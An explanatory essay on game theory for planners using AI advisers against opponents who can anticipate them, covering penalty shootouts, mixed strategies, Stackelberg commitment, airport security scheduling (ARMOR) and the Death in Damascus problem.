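# Planning with AI against opponents who anticipate the planner's model

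## Why planning changes when the opponent can predict you

A planner is a person or organization choosing a plan whose result depends on how an opponent responds. The opponent has interests that conflict with the planner's and may prepare for the plan. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has dealt with this problem since the 1920s. Many planners now use an AI adviser, which here means any model, from a statistical forecaster to a language model, whose output helps them choose.

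An AI adviser can find habits in the opponent's past behavior that the planner would have missed. But the advice also follows patterns, and an opponent who notices them, or who runs a similar model, can predict the planner's next move. So an accurate forecast of the opponent may make the planner easier or harder to exploit, depending on what the opponent can see and how quickly they react.

### The shootout in Moscow

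Football penalty shootouts are a small, well-recorded example. In the Champions League final of May 2008, Manchester United and Chelsea drew 1–1, and United won 6–5 on penalties, according to UEFA. In a shootout, the teams alternate single shots from eleven meters against only the goalkeeper. The ball moves too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it goes, so he mostly has to pick a side, and the kicker wants to predict which side he will pick.

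Before the match the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, who had been recording penalties since 1995, sent Chelsea's manager a report on United. *The Economist's Fear of the Penalty Kick*, a chapter of Kuper and Szymanski's book *Soccernomics* (2009), lists its four points. First, United's goalkeeper, Edwin van der Sar, dived to the kicker's "natural side" more often than most goalkeepers. For a right-footed kicker that is the goalkeeper's right, so Chelsea's right-footed players should shoot to van der Sar's left. Second, they should shoot along the ground or high, because most of the shots he stopped were at middle height. Third, if United's Cristiano Ronaldo paused in his run-up, he was 85% likely to shoot to the goalkeeper's right, and Chelsea's goalkeeper must not move early. Fourth, Chelsea should kick first if it could, but it lost the toss and could not.

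Chelsea's seven kicks went as follows, with left and right as van der Sar saw them.

| Kick | Kicker | Foot | Side the report favored | Side chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ballack | Right | Left | Left | Goal |
| 2 | Belletti | Right | Left | Left | Goal |
| 3 | Lampard | Right | Left | Left | Goal |
| 4 | Cole | Left | Right | Left | Goal |
| 5 | Terry | Right | Left | Left | Hit the post |
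| 6 | Kalou | Right | Left | Left | Goal |
| 7 | Anelka | Right | Left | Right | Saved |

The directions come from Kuper and Szymanski. Babcock (2018), in *Champions League 2008*, gives the same directions but relies heavily on their book. Van der Sar, the goalkeeper, gave his own kick-by-kick account ten years after the match, in *How I cracked Chelsea's strategy in Moscow*. He guesses that he used to dive right 60 to 70% of the time, and he thinks Chelsea had studied this. After Kalou's goal he began to realize that every ball was going to his left. As Anelka prepared to shoot, van der Sar pointed to his left to show Anelka that he knew. He then dived right, and the ball went the same way. A report from the time, The Moscow Times' *Manchester United Edges Chelsea on Penalties*, confirms that he dived right.

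Much of the rest is inference. *Improving the odds of winning in professional football*, a page from the London School of Economics, where Palacios-Huerta was a professor, confirms that his data and methods went into advice for Chelsea, but not that the players used the advice. Palacios-Huerta does not know how the club used it; he concluded that the players were following it from watching the kicks on television. The pattern supports him, because even if each kicker had favored van der Sar's left 60% of the time, six in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. Nobody has established what Anelka intended, either. Kuper and Szymanski presume that he had planned to shoot left and changed his mind under pressure, and van der Sar says that Anelka "took the bait", but neither account quotes Anelka.

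How much the advice helped is also unclear. Kuper and Szymanski think it worked very well for six kicks. But Chelsea scored five of those six, or 83%, and professionals score about 80% of penalties anyway, according to LSE's figures. By Kuper and Szymanski's count, van der Sar dived to the natural side on four of the six kicks. He still picked the correct side three times, on the other two kicks and against the left-footed Cole, who shot to the natural side. The evidence that the advice on Ronaldo helped is stronger. Ronaldo paused, and Chelsea's goalkeeper waited, dived right and saved. That advice concerned a single kick, so United had no series of kicks in which to notice it.

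Van der Sar could predict Anelka's kick without working out the report's actual rule. That rule sent left-footed kickers the other way, but Cole's departure from it made Chelsea's pattern look simpler than it was. Because Anelka was right-footed, the simple rule and the actual one gave the same prediction. Each Chelsea player took only one kick, so none could become predictable individually during the shootout. But if they all followed the same advice, their seven kicks formed one sequence in which van der Sar could see a pattern.

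### The game in four numbers

An invented game lets us measure the value of such advice. A kicker shoots left or right and a keeper dives left or right, with both directions now given from the kicker's point of view. Each entry is the chance of a goal.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 70% |

A penalty kick is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A best response is a player's best choice against a given strategy by the other side. If the keeper always dives left, the kicker's best response is to shoot right. But if the kicker always shoots right, the keeper's best response is to dive right, and then the kicker does better by shooting left. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always do better by switching.

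The kicker can instead use a mixed strategy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions and leaves the choice to chance. Let *p* be the probability of shooting left. If the keeper dives left, the kicker scores 60*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 30*p* percent of the time. If the keeper dives right, the figure is 95*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 25*p*. Raising *p* lowers the first number and raises the second, so the worse of the two is at its best where they meet:

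90 − 30*p* = 70 + 25*p*, which gives *p* = 4/11, or about 36%.

The kicker then scores 79.1% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. By the same calculation, if the keeper dives left 5/11 of the time (about 45%), the kicker scores 79.1% of the time wherever he shoots. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his own strategy. The 79.1% is also the kicker's maximin value, the most he can guarantee whatever the keeper does. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most one side can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it, and this number is called the value of the game.

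Exploitability measures how far a strategy's result falls below the game's value when the opponent plays the best response to it. Always shooting right has an exploitability of 9.1 points, because a keeper who knows about it dives right and cuts the scoring rate to 70%. Always shooting left is worse, at 19.1 points. Choosing a side by tossing a fair coin has an exploitability of 4.1 points, because a keeper who always dives left cuts the scoring rate to 75%. The coin is exploitable even though each kick is unpredictable, because the odds also have to match the payoffs. The equilibrium mix has an exploitability of zero.

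Professional penalty takers come surprisingly close to equilibrium play. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested two predictions of the theory on professional penalties. A player who mixes correctly should do equally well with each of his options, and his choices should not depend on his earlier ones. Both predictions held. LSE reports that kickers sent about 60% of their shots to one side and 40% to the other but scored at about the same rate on both. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, then had professionals play a laboratory game with the same structure as one they face in matches. The professionals again played very close to equilibrium, while college students did not.

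These results are in slight tension with the report to Chelsea, which treated one goalkeeper's tendency as a weakness. A pattern across many players does not rule out that one of them is exploitable. But a goalkeeper who dives to one side 60 or 70% of the time, or does so more often than other goalkeepers, is not necessarily making a mistake. Favoring one side can be the equilibrium when the payoffs differ between sides, so distinguishing an equilibrium from a mistake requires the scoring rates as well as the dives.

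### What the advice is worth

Now suppose the kicker in the invented game has an adviser with an opponent model, a prediction of the opponent's choices that is usually fitted to past behavior. The model predicts that the keeper will dive left 60% of the time, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Shooting left would then score 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 95 = 74%, and shooting right would score 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%. The best response is to shoot right every time, which scores 2.9 percentage points more than the 79.1% that the equilibrium mix scores against any keeper.

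If the keeper anticipates the advice and dives right, the kicker scores 70% of the time, a loss of 9.1 points from 79.1%. If *a* is the chance that the keeper anticipates the advice, a kicker who takes it scores 82 − 12*a* percent on average, which beats 79.1% only while *a* is below about 24%. The kicker needs slightly more than three unanticipated kicks to make up for one anticipated kick.

On these numbers, a team that followed the advice for six kicks unnoticed and got caught on the seventh would still come out ahead in expectation, so Chelsea's defeat is weak evidence that following the report was a mistake. But the chance that the keeper anticipates the advice is small before the first kick, and it was presumably well above a quarter by the time van der Sar pointed to his left. Advice that was worth following at the start can therefore stop being worth following even if the keeper's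 habit and the model's accuracy stay the same.

Kuper and Szymanski write that Chelsea probably lost the trophy because Anelka ignored the advice. That seems too strong, since a goal would only have made the score 6–6 and sent the teams to another pair of kicks. By then, the advice to shoot left had also lost its advantage, which was that van der Sar did not expect it. Babcock thinks the gesture left neither player with an advantage, so each should choose at random. The advice about height still applied, but Anelka did not follow it and hit the ball at middle height.

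The forecast may also be wrong. Always shooting right beats the equilibrium mix only if the keeper dives left more than 5/11 of the time. If an adviser has seen thirty dives, eighteen of them to the left, its estimate is 60% with a standard error of about nine points. A keeper playing the equilibrium mix could produce that record by chance. A kicker with either doubt can shoot right more often than the equilibrium mix calls for, but not always. This gives up part of the possible gain but reduces the loss if the keeper dives right more often than forecast.

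### Holmes, Moriarty and the end of the regress

As Kuper and Szymanski describe it, Anelka knew that van der Sar knew that Anelka knew about the dives to the right. Thinking harder does not resolve this, and the founders of game theory used a detective story to show why. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem", Professor Moriarty wants to kill Sherlock Holmes, who has left London on a train to Dover. From Dover, Holmes can escape to the Continent. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Moriarty follows in a hired train and must decide where to get off.

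Holmes would like to go to Dover. Moriarty can foresee that and go to Dover too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can foresee that as well and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, which is where the argument started. Holmes survives if he reasons exactly one step further than Moriarty. But he can't tell from the situation how many steps Moriarty will take, and Moriarty might also foresee any rule Holmes uses to choose the number of steps.

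John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the problem in their 1944 book, and Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) explains the solution. If Holmes and Moriarty get off at the same station, Holmes dies and his payoff is −100. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty is at Canterbury, his payoff is 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, his payoff is 0, since he is alive but still in England. Moriarty's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed. These values are a judgment, and different ones would give different odds.

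If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *p*, his expected payoff is −100*p* if Moriarty goes to Dover and 150*p* − 100 if Moriarty stops at Canterbury. Both equal −40 when *p* = 0.4. Moriarty's equilibrium strategy is to go to Dover 60% of the time. The men then meet with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* describes Holmes as "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves.

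Mixing ends the regress because, even if Moriarty knows that Holmes will choose Dover with probability 0.4, he expects 40 from either of his own options, and further reasoning can't improve on that. Holmes mixes at odds of 40 to 60 to protect himself when he can't be sure that Moriarty is playing the equilibrium odds. If he were sure, he could pick either station and expect the same −40.

Scientific American recommends the equilibrium odds over a coin toss because they reduce the chance of death from 50% to 48%. This comparison assumes that Moriarty would toss a coin too, but in that case Holmes's expected payoff is better with the coin (−37.5) than with the equilibrium odds (−40). If Moriarty learns that Holmes is tossing a coin, however, he goes to Dover every time, and Holmes's expected payoff falls to −50. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty travel past. The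 article treats this as an optimal choice, but a single action cannot show that Holmes was using a mixed strategy, and he may just have thought one step further than Moriarty.

### Three things an opponent may know

An opponent can have three kinds of information about a planner: its past behavior, the method or model it uses to choose actions, and the draw, meaning the action randomly selected from a mixed strategy on a given occasion.

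Past behavior is the most common basis for prediction. Kuper and Szymanski cite a goalkeeper in a sample collected by the economist Steven Levitt and colleagues, who dived left on all eight penalties he faced; only two of the eight kicks went left. For the 2006 World Cup quarter-final against Argentina, Germany's goalkeeper had a note tucked in his sock with the habits of seven Argentine players, apparently drawn from a database of 13,000 kicks. Such a record helps only if the people it describes act again and keep to their habits. Only two of the seven players took penalties. Both shot where the note predicted, and the goalkeeper saved one.

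An opponent who knows the planner's method can predict even choices that have no precedent. He may infer the method, as van der Sar roughly did from six kicks. He may also use what he knows about himself. Before the 2026 World Cup, *England's AI World Cup masterplan* (Austin and Holmes, 2025) described how England's analysts used AI to profile penalties, cutting the work of collecting one team's record from five days to about five hours. The analysts told each player where to aim, partly based on the opposing goalkeeper's tendencies. A goalkeeper who knows his own tendencies, and knows that England works this way, can guess much of the advice. The two sides may even share a tool. FIFA, football's world governing body, had an AI assistant called Football AI Pro developed for all 48 teams at that tournament. Teams using the same assistant may get different answers, since they can ask different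 questions and add their own data, but sharing it makes the other side's method easier to reconstruct.

An opponent who knows the planner's method can predict its action if the method recommends a single one. When the method produces an equilibrium mix instead, the opponent learns only the probability of each action. In the invented game, knowing those probabilities doesn't help the keeper, and the kicker still scores 79.1% of the time.

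A mix gives no such protection when the opponent can see the draw. If the keeper knows where a shot is going, the kicker scores 60% of the time on the left and 70% on the right. The equilibrium mix then scores 4/11 × 60 + 7/11 × 70 = 66.4%, which is worse than the 70% from shooting right every time. Goalkeepers face the same problem in reverse. Palacios-Huerta's report noted that Ronaldo seemed able to change his mind at the last instant and that he always scored when the goalkeeper moved early. A goalkeeper who moves early reveals the draw, however well chosen the odds behind it. But a planner can safely let the opponent learn the odds of an equilibrium mix, and in some non-zero-sum games the planner does better by going further and fixing a strategy where the opponent can see it, which game theorists call commitment.

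## Choosing between announcing a plan, hiding it and randomizing

A planner deciding whether to announce a plan, hide it or randomize should first ask what the opponent would do if he knew it. A goalkeeper who knows where a penalty kicker will shoot dives to that side, which is the worst outcome for the kicker. Police who test drivers for alcohol, however, can gain by letting drivers know about the tests, because many then stay sober or take a taxi, which is what the police want. The goalkeeper and the drivers are both playing a best response to what they know.

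### Moving first on purpose

Game theorists study announced plans with the leader-follower game, also called the Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and plays a best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader cannot go back on the commitment and that the follower sees it before choosing. In the textbook case of two competing firms, a firm that can fix its output before its rival does may earn much more than if both chose at once.

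A small game shows where the advantage comes from. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays up, because up gives her one point more than down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays left, and each gets one point.

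The leader wants the follower to play right, which he would do if he expected her to play down. Telling him that she will play down does not work, because he knows she could gain a point by switching to up once he had chosen right. But if something binds her to down, his best response is right and she gets 2. This doubles her payoff, even though up gives her more than down against either of his actions.

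Committing to a mixed strategy gives the leader an even higher expected payoff. If she plays up with probability *q*, the follower's expected payoff is *q* from left and 1 − *q* from right, so he prefers right as long as *q* is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is then 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so she wants *q* as high as possible without making him switch back to left. She gets 2.49 at 49% and 2.499 at 49.9%, approaching a limit of 2.5.

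At exactly 50% the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays right and only 0.5 if the follower plays left, so the solution needs a rule about ties. The standard solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of a mixed strategy *x* for the leader and an action *j* for the follower, where *j* is a best response to *x* and no other such pair gives the leader a higher payoff. This means the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Without such a rule this game would have no best commitment, since the leader could always improve on a *q* below one half by raising it slightly. A leader who doubts that the follower will break ties this way can commit to 49.9% and lose only a thousandth of a point.

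The leader reveals the odds but must keep the draw hidden. If she tossed a coin to choose between up and down and the follower saw how it landed, he would answer up with left and down with right, and she would average 1.5. Conitzer points out that randomizing over which action to commit to can never beat committing to the best single action, which gives her 2 in this game.

The leader also has to keep the commitment on every occasion. Once she has persuaded the follower to play right, she would prefer to play up every time, and a follower who sees only one action can't tell whether it was drawn at the promised odds. So a commitment to odds is easiest to believe when the follower can watch many draws, or when the leader lets a procedure choose and does not override it.

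### Why committing to odds cannot hurt

Committing to a single action can be a serious mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses to an opponent who plays paper. But in any two-player game, a leader who commits to the best available probabilities over her actions does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once, provided the follower breaks ties in her favor. She can commit to her strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response. If another commitment would give her a better result, she can choose it instead.

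Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, give the complete analysis, including games in which the tie rule matters. Without the rule, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in a range, but they prove this range is at least as favorable to her as the range of her equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions do not hold for games with three or more players.

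The guarantee also assumes that the leader can commit to any mix of actions. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* analyzes leaders who can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions, and finds that such a leader can end up with less than her worst equilibrium payoff from simultaneous play. The guarantee also compares committing with equilibrium play, so it doesn't ensure the best result against a weak opponent. As Conitzer notes, someone who plays each of rock, paper and scissors a third of the time wins nothing extra from an opponent who always plays scissors.

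In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to odds doesn't help the leader either. The follower's best response is the one that is worst for her, so her best commitment is her maximin strategy, the mix with the best worst case. That strategy earns her the value of the game, which is also what she gets in equilibrium when both sides choose at once. The kicker in the invented penalty game therefore neither loses nor gains by revealing his equilibrium odds. A leader can gain from committing only when the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites and she can steer the follower toward responses that are better for her.

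### One guard and two targets

Security planning includes both kinds of game. Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. An attacker gains 4 by striking the first target when it is unguarded, 1 by striking the second when it is unguarded, and nothing by striking a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, the attacker's expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) for striking that target and *p* for striking the second. Both payoffs are 0.8 when *p* = 0.8.

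| Plan for the guard | Expected loss if the first target is attacked | Expected loss if the second target is attacked | Loss to an attacker who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At the first 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always at the second | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The defender loses 0.8 on average with the 80% plan, even if she publishes the percentages. Flipping a coin makes the guard's position less predictable from day to day, but she loses twice as much that way as she would by always leaving the guard at the first target. As with the penalty kicker, the odds have to fit the payoffs and the draw has to stay hidden. If the attacker can see where the guard is today, the average loss under the 80% plan is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and the defender would do better to keep the guard at the first target.

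*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) has a slightly different example that shows what commitment can add. The two targets are worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, but the defender loses 1 whichever he hits. The defender's best plan is to guard the first target three quarters of the time and the second one quarter, which makes them equally attractive to the attacker. She loses 0.25 on average if he strikes the first and 0.75 if he strikes the second.

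When both sides choose at once, the attacker strikes each target half the time in equilibrium, and the defender loses 0.5. If the attacker can observe her odds, she can guard the first target very slightly less than the equilibrium 75% of the time. He then strictly prefers to strike that target, and her loss falls to just over 0.25.

To do this, the defender has to know what the attacker values. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that if she learns this from his behavior, he may have reason to act as if he had different values.

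### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of this theory began at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. The airport police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and asked for a way to randomize. Until then they had staffed one vehicle checkpoint each day and left it in place all day. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the location followed a fixed sequence that ignored the importance of the targets and eventually repeated. Anyone who recorded the locations for long enough could have predicted the next one.

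A team led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to randomize police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The university's engineering school described the program's display as a blank schedule with a button labeled "randomize". *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the underlying game between a leader, the police, and a follower, the attacker, who watches the checkpoints over time and then picks a road or stays away. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack by that road could do, the chance of catching the attacker there (heavy traffic lowers it) and the kind of attacker. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him.

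The police do not know which type of attacker they face, so ARMOR gives each type its own payoffs and a probability. The police asked for at least four types. From November 2007 the program also assigned dog patrols to the airport's eight terminals, and the largest version of that game had 784 possible police deployments for each attacker type. ARMOR computes the best probabilities to commit to, then uses them to draw a schedule at random. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with two checkpoints to place on three roads, A, B and C, of which C matters least. The program might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

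Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, since they may have intelligence that the program lacks. But people are poor at randomizing, and frequent changes would replace the computed odds with the officers' own habits. The program therefore displays a warning when someone forces an unlikely combination or forbids a likely one. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, users did not modify the recommended schedules.

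ARMOR is an AI adviser in the sense used here, and its makers designed it assuming that the opponent knows the odds it uses. Local television stations and *Newsweek* covered it. According to Taylor and colleagues, the publicity did no harm because an attacker who knows about the program still does not know the day's schedule.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service later used a related program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights, and the Transportation Security Administration tested another, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. The Coast Guard also adopted the approach for its patrols. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) counts these systems among the most successful real-world applications of game theory. Tambe co-wrote that survey and both ARMOR papers, so the assessment is not fully independent.

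### What the evaluations could measure

Most of the numbers that favor ARMOR come from its own model. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with uniform randomizing, which gives every option the same probability. For one Friday's dog patrols, the model scored six dogs assigned uniformly at −1.47 and three dogs assigned by ARMOR at 1.37. A gap this large is believable, given how badly the fair coin does in the two-target example. But the scores assume that attackers respond optimally and that the payoffs, which are expert estimates from the police, are right. Pita and colleagues claim optimality only if the rewards are "accurately modeled".

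Taylor and colleagues tested some of these assumptions. When they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The rule for breaking ties also made little difference to the police's expected payoff, which was similar whether attackers who were indifferent between targets chose the best one for the police, the worst one, or one at random. But they warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule.

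The team also ran laboratory experiments with a game about pirates and treasure, in which the pirates guarded their gold as the police guard terminals. Subjects were paid for performance, and the team varied how much of the defense they could observe, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's method did better than uniform randomizing in every condition. This evidence is useful because real people don't always play best responses, but nobody knows how closely the subjects resemble terrorists.

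Evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one car. Taylor and colleagues call these data encouraging but "not conclusive". They also say the checkpoints appear to be catching potential attackers at a high rate, which goes too far because the data don't show that anyone in those cars was planning an attack, and nobody knows how many weapons got past. The data also include no count from the old system. A comparison would be unfair anyway, because a larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and they had started moving them during the day.

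A security system's main benefit may be deterring attacks, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would give a cleaner comparison, but Taylor and colleagues judge this "at best impractical and at worst unethical". The police also treated their arrest statistics as sensitive. That leaves expert opinion, such as the airport police director's comment that the program "makes travelers safer". Inspectors who look for offenses more common than terrorism can run proper field trials of unpredictable visits, because there are enough violations to count.

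The case for ARMOR over the old schedule rests mainly on sound logic. An observer can work out the next location from a repeating sequence but not from a weighted random draw. We don't know how much safer the airport became.

### When the attacker may not be watching

The leader-follower game assumes that the attacker learns the odds exactly, which is unrealistic. During a given shift at Los Angeles International Airport, the police used one of five checkpoints less than 5% of the time one week and about 24% of the time the next. An observer would need a long record to estimate the odds, and some attackers will not watch at all.

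A leader's best strategy can be a poor one when the follower doesn't see it. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader plays the even mix and the follower plays left whenever he has not observed her commitment. She gets 2.5 if he saw it and 0.5 if he did not. Playing up gives her 1 either way. If *s* is the chance that he sees the commitment, the even mix is worth 0.5 + 2*s*, so it is better than playing up only if *s* is above one quarter.

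*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) identifies a large class of problems in which the planner can ignore whether the opponent observes her strategy. In these security games, the attacker strikes one target, and guarding that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then every strategy that is optimal for the defender when the attacker observes it is also an equilibrium strategy when he does not. The defender also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium strategy the attacker will choose, because hers forms an equilibrium with any of them.

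The proof relies on the fact that, in these games, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a defender committed to a strategy that left the attacker a higher payoff than this minimum. She could then increase the coverage of all the targets that attract him most while keeping them slightly more attractive to him than the rest. He would still attack one of them, but it would be better guarded, so the original strategy cannot have been her best commitment.

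The Los Angeles problem meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. The air marshals' problem does not, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back and so covers flights in sets. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example where this matters. A single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather the attacker strike target 1 than target 2, and the attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4. If the guard covers the first pair with probability *c*, the attacker expects 5 − 3*c* from target 1 and 4 − *c* from target 2, so he prefers target 2 once *c* exceeds one half.

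A defender whom the attacker observes therefore covers the first pair only half the time and spends the other half guarding targets that nobody wants to attack. An unobserved defender has no reason to do that and always covers the first pair. An air marshal could escape the problem by traveling as an ordinary passenger on one of the flights, but this would work only if the attacker believed that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

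Such cases seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each setting. When the attacker could strike only one target, the observed defender's strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when the condition did not hold. The share dropped to zero as they gave the guards more sets of targets to choose from. When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, the two kinds of strategy differed in many games. For those games they propose a model in which the attacker observes the odds with some probability, but they leave what the defender should do to future work.

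Another practical advantage of planning for an observant attacker is that he sees the odds and can choose his best response without knowing the defender's preferences. An attacker who cannot see the odds has to work out what the defender wants and what she will therefore do, and her plan depends on him getting it right.

### A rule for the first decision

A planner who wants to deter an opponent should announce the plan if the opponent's best response would suit the planner and something binds the planner to carry out the plan. Without that binding, the opponent has no more reason to believe the announcement than the follower has to believe the leader's unsupported promise to play down. The planner may also be able to wait for the opponent to move. Leshem and Tabbach model an enforcement authority that can either commit to a level of enforcement or let offenders move first and then respond.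 Commitment does not always benefit the authority, because its value depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result, which compares committing with choosing at the same time, not with moving second.

If the opponent could prepare for any single action in a way that hurts the planner, the planner should choose among actions at random, with odds based on the payoffs. The safest assumption is that the opponent will eventually learn these odds, since anyone who watches long enough can estimate them. In a zero-sum game, the planner loses nothing by assuming this if it plays the maximin strategy. In a security game that meets Korzhyk and colleagues' condition, the planner can use the same odds whether or not the opponent is watching.

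Secrecy is worth the effort for information that the opponent cannot infer from past behavior and that will soon stop mattering. Today's checkpoint locations qualify because the police only need to hide them until the officers are in place. A plan for a single occasion can qualify too, like Chelsea's advice about Ronaldo, which had to stay secret for one kick. A fixed sequence of checkpoints does not qualify, however carefully the police guard the document, because they reveal more of it every day they follow it.

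## When the opponent can reproduce the planner's reasoning

A mixed strategy protects a planner only while the opponent does not know which plan was drawn. An informant or an intercepted message can reveal the draw, but the opponent may also work it out. If a planner follows an AI adviser that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, an opponent with the same model and inputs can run it and get the plan. Randomizing inside the software does not necessarily help, because most programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the program and the seed can compute the same draw.

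### What a leaked draw costs

In the patrol example, with targets worth 4 and 1 to the attacker, guarding the first target 80% of the time costs the defender 0.8 on average if the draw stays secret and 1.6 if the attacker knows it. If he learns the draw with probability *q*, the defender loses on average

0.8(1 − *q*) + 1.6*q* = 0.8 + 0.8*q*.

If she always guards the first target, her loss is 1 whatever the attacker learns. So she should do that instead of randomizing once *q* is above 0.25. The threshold is low because randomizing reduces her loss by only 0.2 when the draw stays secret, but increases it by 0.6 when the draw leaks.

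A compromise, such as guarding the first target 90% of the time, does not help. If she guards it with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.8, her average loss is *p*(1 − 4*q*) + 4*q*. This rises with *p* when *q* is below 0.25, so her best choice is *p* = 0.8. It falls with *p* when *q* is above 0.25, so her best choice is *p* = 1.

Randomizing gains the planner nothing against an opponent who always foresees the result of the draw. The opponent can meet whichever action is drawn with the response that is worst for the planner, and an average of these worst cases can't be better than the best of them. The planner should therefore choose the fixed action whose worst case is least bad. How much the planner loses because the opponent can foresee the draw depends on the game.

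| Game | Best guarantee if the draw is secret | Best guarantee if the opponent foresees it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and two targets (average loss) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Invented penalty game (chance of a goal) | 79.1% | 70% |
| Holmes and Moriarty (payoff to Holmes) | −40 | −100 |

The defender loses little because one of her fixed plans is almost as good as the mix. Holmes is certain to die because Moriarty can meet him at either station. A planner that doubts it can keep its draws secret should therefore look for an option that is tolerable even when the opponent predicts it.

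### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have studied a version of Holmes's problem in which nobody can outguess Moriarty. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced it in 1978 with a story that Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there. Death follows an appointment book written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city he is in, and survives if it names the other one. Suppose he knows all this before he decides whether to flee.

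Under causal decision theory, a person rates each option by what it would cause. He lists the possible states of the world that his choice cannot influence, such as the entry in the book, and weights the outcomes by how likely he thinks each state is. Evidential decision theory instead weights them by how likely each state would be *given* that he chooses the option, so his choice counts as evidence about the entry.

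Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let *d* be the man's probability that the book names Damascus. For a causal reasoner, going to Aleppo is worth 10*d* and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.6, he should go. But once he is about to go, he has strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so *d* falls below one half and staying looks better. If he then decides to stay, *d* rises again, so the advice reverses whenever he is about to follow it. An evidential reasoner avoids this reversal but still gets no useful advice, since death is almost certain in either city.

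Brian Skyrms modeled this kind of deliberation as a process in which a person repeatedly shifts toward the option that currently looks better. Under plausible assumptions, the man comes to think the book is equally likely to name either city, so his options tie. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must already be at this balance point when choosing, and should then randomize at the corresponding odds. James Joyce reaches the same point by arguing that deliberation tells the man more about what he is likely to do and has no drawbacks, so he should use all of that information before choosing. Armendt instead thinks the man can act on his current beliefs at any stage, since further thought does have drawbacks.

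Armendt notes that all three accounts support the same shortcut of recognizing the tie and just picking a city. This is a sensible way to stop deliberating, but it saves the man only if Death cannot foresee how he will pick. Armendt also cites a version by Paul Weirich in which Death would know if the man had used a mixed strategy and would find him wherever he was.

### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, offers to toss a coin that even Death cannot predict. The man goes to Aleppo if it lands heads and stays if it lands tails. Death can still predict whether he will accept the offer and, if he declines it, where he will go.

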